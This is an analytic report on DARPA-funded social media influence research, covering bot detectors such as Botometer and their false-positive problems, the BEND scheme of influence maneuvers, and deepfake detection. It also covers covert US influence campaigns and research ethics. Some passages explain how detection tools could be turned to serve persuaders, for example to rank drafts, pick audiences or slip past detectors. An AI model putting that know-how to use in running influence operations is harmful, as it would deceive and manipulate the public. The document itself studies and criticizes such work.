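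Kettler's briefing does not give the share of influence messages in the test data, so the official scores may have been more realistic than the balanced example. He also listed the false-alarm rate as something to measure, but DARPA set no target for it. The campaign tool could help too, since an analyst can look for clusters of flagged messages instead of reading each one. That works well if the detector's mistakes are scattered at random, but if it keeps mistaking one group of sincere activists for a campaign, those mistakes will also form a cluster.

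This kind of mistake is likely because DARPA defined the signs of influence so broadly. Almost everyone who writes about politics wants readers to believe or do something, and many are angry. A villager whose well is polluted could have written the post about the American base. A detector that correctly identified every agenda, concern and emotion would still flag her post, and an analyst would have to work out whether anyone had organized it.

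### What the teams published

The clearest published result comes from the Illinois team's *Decoding the Silent Majority* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to infer Twitter users' moral and personal values from their profiles and past posts. The team then linked users who shared values, even if they had no contact with each other, in a network of 18,634 people. A model used this network to predict whether a user's reply to a news headline would be positive, negative or neutral.

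The new model was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 58.6% for ChatGPT alone and 43.4% for always guessing the most common answer. For people who had rarely replied to news before, it scored 71.0%, almost ten percentage points better than the next best method. For people it had not seen in training, it scored 62.6%.

This gives DARPA's hypothesis about values limited support. Removing the values lowered accuracy to 66.8%, but removing the users' profiles lowered it more, to 64.5%. The researchers did not compare values with age, sex or income, so the result can't show that values predict responses better than demographics do. The result also covers only people who chose to reply, and a hostile reply doesn't show whether a message changed anyone's mind.

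Sun and colleagues present the method as a way for "content producers" to foresee the effects of their messages and avoid causing conflict. The replies came from a dataset that Sun, Li and colleagues built for *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas* (2023), partly so that producers could "revise unreleased messages". DARPA had told INCAS applicants that simulations and "what if" questions were out of scope, but predicting the response to a message before anyone sends it is close to answering a "what if" question.

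A team at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute worked on agendas and emotions. In *Social Convos*, Bhaumik, Sa and colleagues (2024) studied tweets from the 2022 French election campaign. One group of tweets used the hashtag #Frexit to call for France to leave the European Union. Ten authors wrote about 5% of the tweets in this group but received about 45% of the retweets. Bhaumik and colleagues used a language model to summarize what these ten were promoting, and they mapped who retweeted whom. The paper credits a DARPA contract without naming INCAS, though the subject and contract number fit.

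The ten #Frexit authors retweeted each other heavily, while the leading authors in a second group, which discussed COVID-19, retweeted each other much less. Bhaumik and colleagues suggest that a dense network like the first may be an early sign of an influence operation. It may also be a sign of an ordinary political movement. The #Frexit authors openly supported two politicians, François Asselineau and Florian Philippot, and people who share a cause often pass on each other's posts.

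The researchers checked the summaries by hand against news articles and judged them correct, but did not calculate an F-score. They left precise measures of influence to future work. Their instructions to the model also encouraged it to find something, by telling it to look for "the hidden agendas" behind the messages, although it could answer that there were none.

Neither paper reports a result that can be compared directly with a target. The 70.5% from Illinois is for predicting individuals' replies, while DARPA's target of 0.7 for matching messages with audiences was about the attributes of groups. No public results have turned up for message detection, psychographic attributes, usability or the experiments with analysts. DARPA's *INCAS* page describes the program as complete and gives no scores. The teams may have met every target in tests that DARPA did not publish.

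### From counter-messages to "sensemaking"

In 2011 DARPA asked the SMISC teams for ways to answer an adversary's influence operations with counter-messages. But Kettler told INCAS applicants that the focus was "on sensemaking, not countering influence operations". DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) ruled out any active engagement with the target population, such as posting an advertisement to see how people reacted.

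This changed what DARPA paid researchers to do, but it had less effect on what they might produce. Someone planning a counter-message would also want to know which groups were responding to a campaign and what they cared about. INCAS was applied research, and DARPA expected its tools to be useful across the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government.

DARPA also limited the program to influence operations aimed at people outside the United States. One applicant asked if this meant the tools were only for use overseas. DARPA replied that INCAS was only developing tools for users to test and that the tools would focus on non-US populations "for the INCAS program", but it did not say where those users could use them afterward.

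## Bot detectors, media forensics and network software

DARPA's 2011 social media program lasted about four years, but in 2026 researchers were still using a bot detector that grew out of it. People who use a free tool rarely rebuild it, so they also adopt its makers' choices, such as what counts as a bot and which accounts to train the software on.

### From persuasion campaigns to bots

Indiana University won a three-year, $2 million DARPA grant to design a system for detecting online persuasion campaigns, according to *DARPA award*, a notice from CNetS, the university's network research center. Alessandro Flammini led the project with Filippo Menczer, and Lockheed Martin and the University of Michigan were partners.

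The team began by studying trends. *IU Progress Report November 2013* (Flammini, Menczer and colleagues, 2013) describes software for telling topics that had caught on by themselves from topics that someone had promoted. The software used five kinds of information: who passed messages to whom, wording, timing, emotional tone and account details. Six months later Indiana released BotOrNot, a free website for checking individual Twitter accounts, which used the same five kinds of information plus information about the account's contacts.

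Detecting individual accounts was easier than detecting whole campaigns, but it was a different problem, because not every fake account is a bot (Nieman Lab, 2022). The Internet Research Agency's employees mostly posted by hand, so a perfect bot detector would have classified most of their accounts as human.

The tool described in *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) calculated more than 1,000 features of an account and fed them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote "bot" or "human". The researchers trained it on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. Its AUC was 0.95, meaning that if someone picked one bot and one human at random from the data, the bot would get the higher score 95% of the time. The researchers warned that this figure probably overstated the tool's accuracy because the training data were old.

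The data had another weakness. Davis and colleagues called the 15,000 accounts "manually verified social bots", but the accounts came from an earlier study that used decoy accounts to attract spammers. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the earlier researchers called them "content polluters" and did not claim they were automated. BotOrNot may therefore have learned to recognize the spammers of 2009 and 2010 as much as bots.

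People used the website about 18,000 times in its first eight months. In December 2015 the team opened an interface that let other programs send requests, and it received more than 540,000 in a month. Indiana later renamed the tool Botometer. Davis and colleagues credit DARPA, the National Science Foundation and a private foundation, and say they wanted to "lower the entry barrier" for researchers and reporters.

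### The bot challenge

In early 2015 DARPA tested its social media teams in a four-week contest. The data came from a real competition on Twitter the previous fall, in which teams had used bots to counter anti-vaccine activists. The company Pacific Social replayed the data in a simulated Twitter, with 7,038 accounts and about 4 million tweets. The contestants had to find the 39 pro-vaccine bots without knowing how many there were.

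A correct guess earned one point and a wrong one cost a quarter of a point. A team that found every bot also got a point for each day left in the contest. Subrahmanian, Durst and colleagues report the results:

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiMetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
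| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

These are excellent scores, since only about one account in 180 was a target. But the teams had help an analyst would not normally get. They knew there were bots to find and which side the bots were on, and they learned immediately from the contest server whether each guess was right.

They also relied heavily on people. SentiMetrix found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand, then found 25 more by looking for accounts that resembled them or had links to them. Those 29 accounts gave it enough examples to train a classifier, which found the last ten. The three leading teams concluded that machine learning alone was not enough. Yet Indiana's automatic tool, which any researcher could run without an analyst, was the one that spread through the social sciences.

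### How many of the bots were people?

Botometer gives each account a score, and researchers often choose a cutoff above which they count an account as a bot. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested this practice on 4,134 accounts, including politicians and openly labeled bots, using scores collected daily for three months. The scores distinguished bots from American politicians with an AUC of 0.93, but from German politicians with an AUC of only 0.77.

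They then assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots and applied a strict cutoff of 0.76 from an earlier study. About 59% of the accounts above the cutoff were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of all bots. In a population of 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 3,000 bots and 2,100 people. A researcher who counted the flagged accounts would report that 5% were bots when the true figure was 15%. The day of the test also mattered, since 27% of the newly collected bots scored both above and below the cutoff during the three months.

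Gallwitz and Kreil checked the results of real studies by hand. One study had flagged about 198,000 accounts that tweeted about vaccines. They sampled 132 of these, but 11 no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 belonged to people or organizations and showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and scientists, and at least two had only retweeted an appeal for a sick dog in which the word "vaccinations" appeared.

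They also argue that using the tool to measure how common bots are is circular. Botometer's third version offered a probability that an account was automated, which Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, calculate with Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) · P(bot) / [P(S | bot) · P(bot) + P(S | human) · (1 − P(bot))]

Here S is the account's score and P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots. As with messages from influence campaigns, the rarer bots are, the larger the share of flagged accounts that are false alarms. If a score is four times as common among bots as among humans, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots, but only a 41% chance when 15% are. A researcher who wants to use the score to estimate how common bots are therefore needs to know that share already. Botometer's developers set P(bot) at 15%,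 a figure that, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, came from an earlier version of Botometer.

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who include two of Botometer's developers, reply to the tool's critics. They object that the critics tested it on unusual accounts, such as those of members of Congress, whose staff often post with special software. They count any partly automated account as a bot, while the critics wanted evidence of a malicious machine posing as a person. They also accuse the critics of treating suspended accounts as human.

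The reply is persuasive against Gallwitz and Kreil's broadest claim, that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", because many researchers use other methods, such as looking for groups of accounts that act together. It is much less persuasive as a defense of the vaccine count. Even if all 11 missing accounts were bots, 116 of the 132 accounts in the sample, or 88%, would still be false alarms. A different definition of a bot wouldn't change this if those 116 accounts had no automation at all.

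An earlier study found that 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil used the same cutoff 20 months later and got 51.8%. Cresci and colleagues answer that the model and the accounts were different. In saying so they almost concede the criticism, because if an update can change the answer that much, the original figure was not a reliable count.

Both sides recommend checking a sample by hand. Yang and colleagues also advise researchers to compare the scores of whole groups or try several cutoffs. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser doubt that comparing groups is safe, because different groups of humans can have quite different scores. Indiana also improved the tool, and Yang and colleagues list data from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser among the training material for version 4.

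### After Twitter closed its data

Botometer depended on Twitter for data on every account it scored. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter ended free academic access and set the price of large-scale access at $42,000 a month. Musk had cited Botometer when trying to get out of the purchase, and Botometer's creator objected that the resulting claims were meaningless (Techdirt, *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*).

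Botometer is now mostly an archive. OSoMe's developers' guide, *Botometer X Python API*, says that since June 2024 the tool has supplied scores based on data from before June 2023, calculated by a simpler version that looks only at an account's profile. Researchers with newer data can still submit them for scoring, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. But the archive has no scores for accounts created since June 2023, and language models have made bots much harder to recognize since then.

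Researchers still use it. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) looked up 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation and found scores for about two thirds of them. Twitter had suspended another 14%, so the scores probably left out some of the accounts most likely to be bots. The researchers did at least repeat their comparison with 16 cutoffs. The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) was more cautious. Its researchers inspected all 272 accounts that scored above 0.4 and kept them in the sample because they knew the tool often mistook people for bots.

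### Carley's sixteen maneuvers

Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University has built tools that have stayed much closer to the military. Her program ORA maps the links among people, groups and topics, and another, NetMapper, searches text for words that signal emotion or attitude. She helped devise BEND, a scheme that divides influence campaigns into 16 "maneuvers". She and David Beskow, then an Army officer studying for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, published it in the Army journal *Military Review* in 2019.

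| | Changing what people discuss | Changing who talks to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Engage, explain, excite, enhance | Back, build, bridge, boost |
| Negative | Dismiss, distort, dismay, distract | Neutralize, nuke, narrow, neglect |

In *Social cybersecurity*, Carley (2020) describes a case from Ukraine in which young men who didn't know each other were posting provocative pictures of women. Bots mentioned several of them in the same tweets, and the men began to follow one another, which is a "build" maneuver. Once the group had formed, the bots occasionally tweeted about where to get guns and how to join the fighting. The network data show that a group formed, but not whether the tweets led anyone to take up arms.

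The Navy and the Army supported this work. Navy SBIR, the Navy's small business research program, lists an investment of $1.24 million in Carley's company for software based on BEND, and another $1.35 million to put the software to use. Military staff have tried it in exercises, including a NATO one in 2018. The Pentagon hopes for this kind of transition, in which a professor's idea becomes a company's product and then a tool for military staff. Carley also leads a five-year Defense Department project on covert online campaigns, worth about $5 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Indian American led team gets DOD grant to focus on elections*.

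*AI-Enabled Social Cyber Maneuver Detection and Creation* (Hicks, 2025), by one of Carley's doctoral students, identifies the main weakness. BEND defines maneuvers by their effects, but the software infers them from the wording of messages and the sender's place in the network. For example, a "boost" is supposed to make a group grow or seem to grow, but the software can report one when nobody has joined. Hicks proposes measuring what happens to the network afterward, which would be an improvement.

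Outsiders would also struggle to check the software, because NetMapper's mix of word cues is proprietary. People chose the words in the software's dictionaries, although the Navy claims on its page that the software "does not apply human bias".

### Detecting falsified media

DARPA's Semantic Forensics program (SemaFor) began in 2019, after an earlier program, Media Forensics, had looked for signs of tampering in images and video. SemaFor extended the search to errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings in a generated portrait or a news photo that doesn't fit its caption. DARPA reasoned that a forger has to get every detail right because a defender can expose a forgery by finding a single mistake.

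DARPA wanted software that could detect falsified media, work out where they came from, and judge whether someone had made them for a malicious purpose. It paid teams at universities and companies, including Purdue University and the software firm Kitware, to build the detectors, and others to create fakes for testing them. In 2021 the chipmaker Nvidia gave the researchers pictures from its StyleGAN3 image generator before releasing the generator, so they could test whether their detectors recognized fakes from a generator not used in training.

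In 2024, as the SemaFor program was ending, DARPA published a catalog of open-source tools and launched AI FORCE, a series of public contests in detecting AI-generated images. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, later agreed to continue the work. SemaFor thus left behind both detectors and a way to keep testing them. Botometer's users would have benefited from that kind of testing much earlier.

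Such testing is badly needed. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes and genuine media that people had encountered online in 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them, though not DARPA's in particular. The detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older tests. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a nearly perfect detector whose AUC halves does no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as the researchers expected human forensic analysts to do.

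Image and video generators have improved much since 2024, so a detector that nobody has retrained will probably do even worse in 2026. Ordinary people and businesses now also use AI to make pictures, so knowing whether a picture is AI-generated is less useful. Analysts increasingly need to answer DARPA's third question, about malicious purpose, and the answer usually depends on who posted the picture and what they claimed about it.

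### Cheap questions and costly ones

Free tools change research by making some questions easier to study than others. One version of Botometer could check 43,200 accounts a day, according to Yang and colleagues, so a student could score a politician's 100,000 followers in less than three days and report what share were bots. Finding out whether those bots changed anyone's mind takes much more work. For a 2018 study, Christopher Bail and colleagues surveyed Twitter users before and after paying them to spend a month following a bot that shared opposing political views, and found that the Republicans became more conservative.

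If cost affects what researchers study, studies that count bots should far outnumber experiments like Bail's. The available figures fit this but don't prove it. A Google Scholar search for Botometer or its old name returned 918 results in July 2020 and 1,720 in May 2022, though some of those papers only mention or criticize the tool. Yang and colleagues found 911 publications on social bots, more than 200 of them from 2020. Of the ten papers they list as most central to the field, Bail's is the only one whose title indicates a test of whether opinions changed.

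Carley's review of social cybersecurity, a field she helped to found, covers 1,437 papers. It lists network analysis, data mining and artificial intelligence as the main methods, and disinformation as the largest topic. Military and intelligence needs may partly explain this pattern. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), which set out a research agenda for intelligence analysis, lists a focus on "operationally useful applications" as one of the things that unite social cybersecurity researchers.

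But the 2016 election would have made bots a popular subject even without a free detector. Twitter's price increase is a better test because it raised the cost of research suddenly and for reasons unrelated to science. Murtfeldt and colleagues found that the number of studies using Twitter data had grown by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13% after the company began to charge. The drop would probably have been larger if researchers had not had old data to analyze.

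This suggests that cost matters a great deal, but that DARPA was not the only organization lowering it. Until 2023, Twitter gave every university its data for free. At $42,000 a month, three years of that data would cost about $1.5 million, three quarters of Indiana's DARPA grant.

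## How a tool for detecting persuasion can serve persuasion

Anyone can download a free bot detector, including someone who runs bots and wants to check which of them pass as human. The dual-use worry about influence research is broader. To recognize effective messages, software needs some measure of what makes them effective, and a persuader could use that measure to write better ones. This argument is broadly sound, but many of the tools DARPA paid for measured something other than effectiveness.

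### Ranking drafts

If software could score a post for persuasiveness, a persuader could write several versions and publish the one with the highest score. How much that would help depends on how closely the scores match real effects. Suppose both follow bell curves. On average, the top-scoring of *n* drafts then beats a typical draft by

gain = r · σ · eₙ

Here r is the correlation between score and effect, σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and eₙ is the average value, in standard deviations, of the largest of *n* random draws. For ten drafts, eₙ is about 1.54.

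If a typical draft changes the minds of 2% of its readers and σ is one percentage point, a perfect score would raise the share to about 3.5%. A score with a correlation of 0.2 would raise it to only 2.3%, but that is still about 3,000 more people if a million read the post.

The INCAS detectors may not have reached even a correlation of 0.2, because DARPA asked for software that identified a post's agenda, concerns and emotion, not its effects. A clumsy rant could therefore score high without convincing anyone. A pattern in existing posts may also disappear when someone copies it on purpose. After Hurricane Sandy, language about care and loyalty was correlated with talk of giving, but appeals written in that language did not reliably raise donations.

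Detectors are more useful for hiding a campaign than for improving it. Someone who knows which posts a detector flags can avoid publishing them, whether or not the detector measures persuasion. Defenders can make this harder by keeping their methods secret, as social media companies often do, but then outsiders can't check for false alarms.

### Choosing an audience

DARPA planned to test whether the INCAS audience models could estimate the traits of people responding to messages from the signs of influence in those messages. It also planned to test the reverse, in which a model started with a group's traits and estimated the "influence indicators they will respond to", in Kettler's words. An analyst could use this second estimate to guess whom an adversary will target next, but someone planning an influence campaign would want the same estimate.

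The advertising study that Kettler cited as evidence for such matching found a 50% rise in purchases, but the number of purchases was small. One of the study's campaigns, for a beauty retailer, reached about three million people and led to some 390 purchases. Dean Eckles and two colleagues also objected in 2018 that Facebook's software had helped decide who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start.

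People can also respond strongly because they disagree. A model trained on angry replies may pick out the people a campaign is least likely to win over. Analysts tracking a divisive campaign would still want to know about them, and so would a persuader who only wanted to provoke conflict.

### Comparing campaigns

A simulator could be very inaccurate and still help a persuader choose between two messages, which is the best argument for taking SocialSim's weak forecasts seriously. If a simulator predicts 200,000 shares for one message and 100,000 for the other, and the true figures are 20,000 and 10,000, the ranking is still correct.

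But the simulator has to respond to the difference between the messages. SocialSim's topic-based models could not be used to choose between two messages on the same topic, and Maiorano's simulated readers were poor at choosing between headlines. Even a correct forecast of how often a message will be shared does not show whether anyone will believe it.

It is often easier for persuaders to publish both versions and see what happens, as advertisers do every day. A simulator matters most to someone who can't risk a public trial, such as a military planner preparing for a crisis.

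### Access, trust and feedback

None of these tools provides an audience that trusts the speaker. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose operators used fake journalists and a think tank as fronts. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, the operators used ChatGPT and placed their material in real news outlets. OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, the first it had considered high-impact. The operators relied on credibility that real editors had earned, which a better classifier would not have given them.

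Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the Pentagon has also shown interest in using AI for overseas propaganda. AI can increase the amount and quality of such material, but it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion, according to DiResta (2026) in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

Persuaders also need to know whether they are succeeding. Western militaries often measure what they did rather than whether it had the desired effect, according to the Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026). DARPA asked for measures of effect in 2011. A good one would have been the most valuable product for both defenders and persuaders, but most of the published research measured spread, wording or accounts instead.

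### What DARPA wrote about use

DARPA's calls for proposals include limits as well as aims that sound offensive. In the SMISC call, DARPA wanted help to "detect, classify, measure, track and influence events in social media" and hoped for "more agile use of information in support of operations". It restricted counter-messaging to "detected adversary influence operations", but placed no such restriction on influencing "events".

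DARPA said the two ultimate goals of Narrative Networks were the "generation of positive behavioral outcomes, such as building trust" and the prevention of outcomes such as indiscriminate violence. Building trust is a form of persuasion, and DARPA did not specify who should come to trust whom.

INCAS had the clearest limit, since Kettler ruled out countering influence operations. His briefing suggested that analysts to test the tools be recruited from several schools, including the Army's special warfare school, which trains its psychological operations soldiers. These soldiers study enemy propaganda and produce their own, so the suggestion fits a defensive program, but some of the testers might later have run influence campaigns. The limit applied only to the program, not to testers who had left it or to anyone who received the software.

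### The accounts exposed in 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave data on them to outside researchers. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) describes them as the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that open-source researchers had studied. The Twitter data contained 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts. Some of the accounts belonged to an openly acknowledged US government messaging campaign, and the rest to covert campaigns that ran for almost five years.

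The covert accounts promoted US interests in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab world, and attacked Russia, China and Iran. They used computer-generated faces and posed as independent news outlets. Some groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a clear sign of automation or tight coordination.

The tweets drew little response, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Two videos in the Central Asian campaign reached hundreds of thousands of views, but one was about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared their connection to the US military.

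Likes and retweets are an incomplete measure, because people can read and believe a post without liking or sharing it. Still, these figures suggest that the operators either lacked special knowledge of how to reach people or could not use it.

Graphika and the Stanford researchers did not say who was responsible for the network. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and Meta named the United States. That November, Meta linked the network to people associated with the US military.

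### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Two years later, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed a more harmful operation, in which the US military had used fake accounts to spread distrust of Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. The campaign began in spring 2020 in the Philippines, where Reuters identified at least 300 accounts, most posing as Filipinos. It then spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where accounts told Muslims that China's vaccines contained pork gelatin.

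Psychological operations staff and contractors ran the program from Tampa, Florida. One senior officer told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior State Department officials objected, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 let commanders bypass them.

Facebook warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that its staff had easily spotted the accounts. The Biden White House ordered the military to stop in spring 2021, though some of the posts continued for months.

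The posts' effect on vaccination is unknown. Reuters could not determine how many people saw them or whether anyone died because of them. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but China's Sinovac vaccine had been available there only since March, and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos suspicious of vaccines.

The Pentagon defended the general practice and gave few details. A spokeswoman, Lisa Lawrence, did not deny the Reuters report, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). A senior defense official told Reuters that an internal review also found other messages "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. The department then withdrew parts of Esper's order, told commanders to work closely with US diplomats,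 and restricted messaging aimed at whole populations.

The Pentagon admitted more in private than in public. In a document described in Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024), it told the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and had "made some missteps". In public, another spokesman said an initial review had found the military "not responsible" for the troubling posts Reuters had cited about the Philippines. He would not say whether contractors had run the accounts that posted them.

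### No public link to the research

No public evidence connects either operation to DARPA's research programs. Neither the Graphika and Stanford report nor Reuters' investigation mentions SMISC, Narrative Networks, SocialSim or INCAS. INCAS can't have helped start the vaccine campaign, because DARPA was still briefing applicants in October 2020. SMISC had ended by then, so the operators could in principle have obtained its software, but their methods didn't require it. Fake profiles, recycled slogans and scheduled posts were all common before 2011.

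The lack of evidence means less than it would for an open program, because the military keeps these operations secret and publishes little about where DARPA's software goes. Settling the question would require contracts, software records or testimony. The public record suggests that the operation needed better research and an official willing to stop it.

The clearest connection between research and these operations is that public research on detecting influence operations helped to restrain an American one. Reuters' source said the Pentagon's review intensified after the Stanford researchers exposed some of the accounts. But the review also criticized the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. Being caught can teach an organization to hide better rather than to stop. In February 2024 the same company won a $493 million contract to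 continue providing clandestine influence services.

### Who gains from open publication

Supporters can make a strong case that the research is mainly defensive. Defenders need software and shared data to find a few campaigns among millions of ordinary posts. A persuader can start with a handful of accounts and see what works. Open publication also lets journalists, foreign universities and critics of the Pentagon use the findings. If DARPA had classified everything, the military would have kept whatever offensive value the work had, and the public would have lost the means to detect military campaigns.

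The case against open publication is that hostile governments can read the research too, while transition gives the US military finished software that the public never sees. Both then have what they need to persuade, but the people they target have only the journal articles. Rand Waltzman, who created SMISC, shared part of this worry. In the Information Professionals Association's September 2015 essay *Weaponization of the Information Environment*, he wrote that the "biggest fear" was that adversaries would be the main beneficiaries of the program's work.

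Waltzman blamed American law and did not want less publication. He proposed a Center for Cognitive Security that would bring together scientists, marketers and political campaigners to build defenses. A month later, Waltzman (2015) went further in *The U.S. Is Losing the Social Media War*, writing that adversaries had "unrestricted use of our own technology against us", while the United States was barred from using it in its own defense.

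The evidence for this is thin. Waltzman's main example is from 2006, when Iraqi militiamen rearranged the bodies of fighters killed by US troops to make them look like murdered worshippers. They posted pictures online within about an hour, and the US military took almost three days to respond. This was five years before SMISC, and the militia needed cameras and speed, not network science. The US military was also less helpless than he suggested, since Reuters found that it had been using fake accounts since about 2010.

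The argument that this research protects people is stronger for detection than for the research as a whole. Outsiders have already used a published method for spotting coordinated accounts to help hold a government responsible for its actions. A model of which groups respond to which appeals has no comparable record of protecting anyone, and would be more useful to a persuader if it worked.

### Why biology has a review

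Biologists have faced a similar problem with dangerous germs. By 2011, two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A federal advisory board first asked them to leave key details out of their papers, then supported publishing revised versions. In 2012 the US government began requiring agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ spread more easily. President Trump ordered a stricter replacement for the government's rules in May 2025.

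Influence research has no system in which someone other than the researchers considers possible misuse and decides whether a project should go ahead. Ethics boards protect the people taking part in a study, but under federal rules they should not count the long-range effects of applying its findings among the risks. Some AI conferences have asked authors to discuss possible misuse, which is a much weaker check than an outside decision.

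Nobody can list dangerous findings about persuasion the way biologists list dangerous germs, because health officials, advertisers and politicians all use the same findings. A lab accident could start a pandemic, whereas any harm from a leaked paper on moral framing would be gradual and impossible to measure. A rule for federal grants would not apply to companies, which run far more persuasion experiments than universities do. In the United States, any official who decided which kinds of persuasion are too dangerous to study would also come close to judging political speech.

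The Defense Department funds influence research and also runs influence operations, so if it reviewed the research for misuse, it would have to judge its own plans. A health agency that funds flu research doesn't have this conflict, because it has no plans to release the virus.

It would be more practical to review only tools that pick out individuals likely to do what a message asks, and only after the tools have been tested on real behavior. Few of the published studies would qualify. The clearest candidate is *Who Will Retweet This?*, which tested its predictions on real strangers.

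## Consent, privacy and accusations of censorship

Researchers asked strangers to retweet a message about bird flu, although the strangers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. In the United States, whether researchers may do this depends partly on who funds the work, because the strictest consent rules come with federal money.

### People and posts

Most federal agencies that fund research follow the Common Rule. It applies when researchers interact with living people or use private information that could identify them. A review board at the university or hospital weighs the risks and normally requires informed consent, meaning that people learn what the study involves and agree to take part. The board can waive consent if the risks are minimal and the study could not practicably be done otherwise.

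Human research funded by the Defense Department needs approval from military reviewers as well as a local review board. In its 2011 call for SMISC proposals, DARPA warned applicants that the local review could take one to three months and the military review another three to six. Researchers could not spend DARPA's money on human research until both groups had approved it. A separate law forbids the department to fund experiments on people without their advance consent, with narrow exceptions.

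Arizona State University exempted the early video tests in its DARPA project on stories from full review, but an Army office still had to look at them, according to the team's first report to DARPA. The brain scans also needed approval from the hospital that would do them. In January 2013, the team told DARPA that Army reviewers wanted a clearer screening question about curved spines.

A researcher who collects ten million public tweets may not need the users' consent or a review board's approval. Review boards generally don't count public posts as private information, and a researcher who only reads them doesn't interact with anyone. The rule for watching people in a park is similar. But software can guess a writer's values or politics from posts that never mention them, as the INCAS audience models were meant to do. Under the Common Rule, whether the posts were private matters much more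 than what someone can infer from them.

DARPA's contracts filled part of this gap. The team supplying SMISC's data had to certify that it had not collected personally identifiable information about Americans in violation of privacy law or Pentagon policy, though it could still collect such information where both allowed it. For INCAS, Kettler asked applicants for the data contract to explain how they would find such information and remove it "when necessary". Removing it completely would be difficult, because mapping who retweets whom requires some way to tell accounts apart.

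Since 2009, a law has barred the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda inside the United States unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Military doctrine also reserves psychological operations for foreign audiences. Neither rule stops researchers from studying Americans' posts.

Ethics rules for research don't protect foreign audiences from military operations either. Since 2019 the Common Rule has explicitly excluded authorized defense and intelligence operations from its definition of research. The military needed no ethics board's approval to tell Filipinos that Chinese vaccines were dangerous, while Arizona State's team needed two reviews to show volunteers short videos, some of them about organ donation.

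### Facebook's emotion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that collects friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook, working with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, wanted to know whether emotions spread online. Software labeled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. It then hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Each group had a control group, for which the software hid posts at random. People could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

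When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so this amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the other direction. Cohen's d was 0.02 at most, while DARPA later wanted at least 0.5 from the INCAS tools. With about 155,000 people in each group, even a difference this small is unlikely to be due to chance, but counting words can't show that anyone felt sadder.

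The paper came out in June 2014 and caused an uproar. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies two main complaints: people had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. The researchers had argued in the paper that accepting Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided the project was outside its responsibility because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes.

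Verma, the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Verma still considered it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The journal kept the paper in print with this notice attached.

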